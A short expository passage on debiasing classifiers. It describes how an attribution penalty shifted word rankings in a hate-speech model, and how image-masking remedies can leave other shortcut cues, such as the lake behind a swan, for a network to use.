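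Kennedy and colleagues saw signs of this when they ranked words by average attribution before and after applying the penalty. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, and words that often accompany hate, such as "traitor" and "poisoned", moved up, as the researchers wanted. But "alive" also rose 1,013 places and "stayed" rose 5,606, though neither has an obvious connection to hate speech. Averages for rare words are noisy, so these two rises may be due to chance in the test set.

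Chen and colleagues' method carries a similar risk. If it masks a swan's head and neck, the remaining evidence includes both the wings and the lake, and training rewards the network for using either. After applying any of these remedies, the developer should repeat the search for cues on the new model, because the old list describes the previous model's shortcuts.
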